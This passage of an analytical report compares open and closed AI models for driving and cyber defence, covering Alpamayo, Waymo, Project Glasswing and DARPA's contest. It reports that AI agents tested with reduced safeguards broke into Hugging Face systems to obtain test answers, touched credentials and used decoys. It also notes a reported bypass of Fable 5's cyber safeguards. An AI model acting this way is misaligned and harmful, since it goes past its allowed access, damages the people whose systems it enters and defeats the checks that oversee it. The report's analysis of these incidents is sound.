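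They also found that extra training could raise a planner's open-loop score but make it drive worse. The usual training method raised the score from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop tests the planner's success rate fell from 82% to 78% and its collision rate rose from 4% to 12%. The retrained planner tended to start each new path about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car was moving. This hardly affected the score for a whole path, but the car kept speeding up because it followed only the first half-second or so of each path before planning again. The researchers fixed this by training the planner on the consequences of its own speed, which raised its success rate to 95%.

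The closed-loop tests used 90 four-second events in computer-generated video, half of which the original planner had failed in open-loop tests. These tests were enough to expose the problem but far too few to show that a car is safe. Because the models were open, Toyota could find and correct faults that the original developers might never have seen on their own cars. A carmaker using Alpamayo would have to do similar work for each new camera arrangement.

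### Alpamayo on the road

Reports conflict on whether any customer is already driving a car with an Alpamayo-based model. In January, *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars will debut* (Kundu, 2026) reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first such car and would reach American roads within three months. In August, NVIDIA said it expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. It also listed Mercedes as a partner for its wider driving products but not for Alpamayo. The CLA may have gone on sale with other NVIDIA software. No one appears to have publicly confirmed that any production car runs a distilled Alpamayo model.

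NVIDIA counted more than 600,000 downloads of Alpamayo by August, but Marco Pavone, the company's director of autonomous vehicle research, warned against treating downloads as deployments.

The safety evidence for the CLA does not settle much either. Kundu notes that it earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, with 94% for protecting adults and 93% for protecting pedestrians. These ratings largely measure how well the car protects people in a crash and whether it brakes in an emergency, not how well a reasoning model handles a junction. The car's "Level 2++" system also leaves a human driver responsible for watching the road, whereas the robotaxis NVIDIA envisions for Alpamayo would have no driver. A carmaker planning a robotaxi would need test results for its own student model in its own vehicle, and none seem to have been published for an Alpamayo-based car.

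### Waymo's closed system

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does not publish its driving model, so outsiders can't run it in AlpaSim or replace its reasoning with their own. Waymo did its early testing itself, at first with safety drivers behind the wheel, and opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In California it also needed permits from two state agencies. In August 2023 it received the permit that let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

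Companies that run automated cars in the United States must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo also publishes its mileage and crash records. According to Waymo's data, its cars drove 96 million miles without a human driver up to June 2025. They had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo makes this comparison itself, and serious crashes are rare enough to leave some uncertainty. But the data covers the complete system that carries passengers on real roads, which none of the Alpamayo studies can measure.

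Outsiders tend to find faults in Waymo's cars on the street. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo could update its whole fleet, but the district recorded more violations after the first attempted fix. Waymo issued a software recall that December. If outside researchers had been able to run Waymo's model in a simulator, they might have tested how it responded to stopped school buses before the cars encountered them on the road.

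Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, when there was no open model like Alpamayo to build on, so its long head start doesn't show that closed development is faster. A driverless taxi based on Alpamayo would still need the same California permits as Waymo's, but a driver-assistance system like the CLA's wouldn't need them, because a human remains in charge.

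## Cyber defence: selected access to Claude Mythos Preview and open models at Hugging Face

Only Waymo can run its driving model, but Anthropic gave some outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to check their own code, but did not put it on general sale. Three months later, Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in switched to an open model because the safeguards on closed models had blocked their work.

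For models used in clinics and cars, the main concern was whether anyone had tested them before people relied on them. Cyber defenders use models to test other software, so it also matters how soon they get access and how soon someone fixes the flaws they find.

### Who got early access

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in credits for the model and donated $4 million to groups that help open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers.

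In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some work in power, water and healthcare, sectors that had few members in the first group. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Starting with such organisations makes sense, because a fix at Microsoft protects many customers who will never use Mythos Preview. A hospital outside the programme gets that protection when it installs the update, but it can't use the model to check software its own staff wrote or to investigate an attack in progress. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even 100,000 would be about 500 times as many as it had let into the programme by June.

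### What they found and what got fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

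Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By that date, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this presumably leaves out the unpatched flaws, which would make the process look faster than it was. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

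Anthropic's public dashboard tracks open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures below come from a message archived by Openwall (2026), a security site, and the November figures from the dashboard itself (Anthropic (2026)):

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
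| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog. Some of the reports will turn out to be mistaken or too minor to fix, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. Anthropic may also have missed some patches. But it counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers publish a fix, even if few users have installed it.

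Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this human review is now the slowest step, and that it has not yet had the capacity to report every confirmed flaw.

Outsiders have questioned the figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed public ledger about five months into the project. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but Anthropic's own reviewers had found a similar problem. By May they had confirmed a high or critical rating for only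 62% of the findings they checked. Anthropic's early estimates of how many serious flaws it had found in open-source code were therefore probably too high.

The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason for withholding them, since they would help attackers until users update their software. It has since published some details, after the agreed waiting periods ended, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's claims about the undisclosed flaws.

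Publishing the model's weights would not have solved the shortage of people to fix flaws, and might have made it worse by letting many more people send reports. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, according to Willison (2026). Companies that fix their own code are quicker. Customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays researchers to work on a flaw until the project accepts a fix, according to OpenUK.

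### The race to patch

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a hospital's records software on 1 March, and the maintainers publish a fix on 15 March. The hospital installs it on 14 April, after checking that the update won't disrupt its wards. An attacker can study the published fix to work out where the flaw was. If that takes six weeks, the hospital will already have installed the fix, but if it takes two days, the attacker has four weeks to exploit the flaw. An attacker who had found the flaw independently on 1 March would have had more than six weeks.

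AI shortens the time attackers need to turn a published fix into an attack. This used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic reports that the best models have largely removed that obstacle. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that an open model could build such an attack before users had received the fix. If a model speeds up both finding and exploiting flaws, the hospital can end up worse off unless its suppliers also release patches faster and it installs them sooner.

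Suppliers appear to be fixing flaws faster. In June 2026 notable organisations published about 1,550 high- or critical-severity flaws, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). Organisations usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, so the increase is encouraging, although the count also includes flaws found without AI. Installing all those fixes is still a lot of work for a hospital.

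Giving defenders a model first lets them start fixing flaws sooner. How much this helps depends on how many they can fix, and how many users install the fixes, before attackers get a comparable model.

### How long the head start lasts

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks that require a long series of steps. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI used a different measure in October and put the lag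 at six to seven months, so it may not be shrinking steadily.

AISI calls this gap preparation time because it lets defenders with access to the best closed models find and fix their weaknesses before anyone can run an equally capable model without the developer's controls.

If the lag of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, a comparable open model would have appeared between August and November 2026. At the start of November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, so the head start would have been too short to fix most of them. But AISI cautioned that its estimate might not apply to Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump in ability. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so the results may overstate what these models could do against a well-run company.

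The preparation time is also more useful to some organisations than to others. Apple and Microsoft could spend it searching their own code, while most hospitals could only wait for updates and try to install them quickly.

### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

From 9 to 13 July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and that the models had been trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its first account on 16 July.

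Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the agents. They needed to know what had happened and in what order, which credentials the agents had touched, and which actions were decoys. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company did not name the models, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that they included Claude Opus and Fable.

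Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and completed the analysis. It says using AI let it do in hours what would take days in an ordinary investigation, but it gave no more precise figure. A closed model might have been just as fast if it had accepted the logs. The time saving therefore came from using AI, and the open weights made it possible to use AI at that moment. In a later, more detailed reconstruction, the company also used GLM-5.2 and other open models to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

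Another benefit of running the model in-house was that the attack data and the credentials in it stayed inside the company.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story because its business depends on open models. However, OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies first made contact.

GLM-5.2 had been public for only about a month. Hugging Face does not describe testing it for this kind of work beforehand, and it advises other defenders to have a model "vetted and ready before an incident". Deployment seems to have come before testing, as it did in many Chinese hospitals. The risk was smaller here because investigators could compare the model's account with their own system records. But if the model had missed a stolen credential, the company might have left the attacker a way back in.

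### Would vetted access have been enough?

Closed developers already had ways to loosen their safeguards for security work. In May 2026 OpenAI had launched Daybreak, which gives verified defenders special access to GPT-5.5 and reserves a more permissive version for approved tasks such as red-teaming. Anthropic was running a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals whose legitimate work its safeguards would block. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme after the break-in.

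If Hugging Face had joined one of these schemes in June, it could probably have used a closed model for much of the log analysis, and that model might well have been better than GLM-5.2. Vetted access could have solved the problem of refusals if the approval had covered incident response and arrived before the attack. OpenAI judges each application on the applicant's identity, purpose and capabilities, and a hospital may not think of applying until it is under attack. The security training company SANS warns that "an exception process is not a fallback" and advises defenders to test an open model in advance.

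Vetted access would still have meant sending the data outside Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had chosen OpenAI's service, it would also have unknowingly sent evidence about the break-in to the company whose models were responsible.

A defender can also lose access to a closed model through no fault of its own. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. Soon afterwards it disabled the model for customers because of a government directive, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). Officials had received reports that somebody had bypassed the safeguards on cyber tasks, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). A hospital that relied on Fable 5 to investigate attacks would have had to find a replacement. If it had run GLM-5.2 on its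 own servers instead, no outside party could have switched the model off.

A downloaded model still needs suitable hardware and somebody who knows how to run it. Hugging Face had both, while a small hospital may have neither. The hospital could pay a hosting company to run GLM-5.2, which would probably be fairly cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.AI's prices and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the hospital would again be sending its data to another company.

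In response to the refusals, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued that American developers had no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. But Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and shared its feedback with the providers. Its staff needed an exception for people who could show they were defenders, and dropping the limits for everybody would have helped attackers too.

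### Fine-tuning in DARPA's contest

Defenders who have a model's weights can also adapt it, as the winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did. In the final of the two-year contest, held in August 2025, seven teams used systems they had built to find and patch flaws automatically in 54 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, of which the systems found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

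The winner, Team Atlanta, used fine-tuned versions of the smallest Llama 2 model as one part of a larger system, according to a comparison by CyberSecAI. Thinking Machines cites this win to argue for giving defenders fine-tuning access, but the contest did not measure how much the fine-tuning contributed. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, wrote in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that it knew of no finalist besides Team Atlanta that had used fine-tuned models, so a team could evidently come close to winning without them.

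Every finalist also had access to closed models, with $50,000 in credits each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for the final. Team Atlanta's victory is therefore better evidence for combining a specialised open model with other tools than for replacing closed models with open ones. A hosted fine-tuning service could also have supported some of this work, since the contest code was already public and the team had no patient records to protect.

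The systems submitted their patches in an average of 45 minutes, while maintainers took two weeks on the serious Glasswing flaws they fixed. These times aren't directly comparable, because a contest system can submit a patch as soon as it has written one, while a maintainer has to check that the patch doesn't break the many programs that depend on the code. Still, tools like these could do some of the maintainers' work. DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems as open-source software and offered another $1.4 million for adding the technology to software used in critical infrastructure. Maintainers can use and improve those systems whether the models inside them are open or closed.

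### Whether open release favours defenders

The signatories of the July letter argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, while Amodei doubted that wide access would favour defenders. The two cases support the signatories on one kind of work and Amodei on another.

Open weights gave Hugging Face a practical advantage because it needed a model that would read the attack logs immediately and keep them private. It did not need the most capable model, and its use of an already public one did not help attackers. Willison describes a similar case in which a developer was investigating how easily agents could find a newly fixed flaw. When Claude Fable refused the task, the developer switched to DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model.

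Searching widely used software for unknown flaws is different, because defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers. Mozilla could fix 271 flaws in Firefox before a comparable model was available to everybody. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, thousands more defenders could have used it immediately. But attackers could have started using it the same day, and maintainers were already falling behind on the bug reports they had.

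Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the abilities attackers already have. Papadatos of SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2, disagrees, and told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't. This seems right for hospitals with old equipment and small IT departments. A company like Hugging Face can start using a new model during an attack, so it gains much more from wide access than those hospitals do.

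Keeping weights private does not remove the danger either, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on closed models. But OpenAI could deactivate the unreleased model involved, which it could not have done with a copy the attacker had downloaded.

A developer could delay publishing the weights of its most capable model while defenders use a hosted version to find and patch flaws. The delay would harm incident responders relatively little if they already had an open model as good as GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the best closed models when Hugging Face used it. The delay would give Mozilla and the maintainers of other software more time to fix flaws and get the fixes to users. But a rival could cut that time short by publishing an equally capable model first, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-2.
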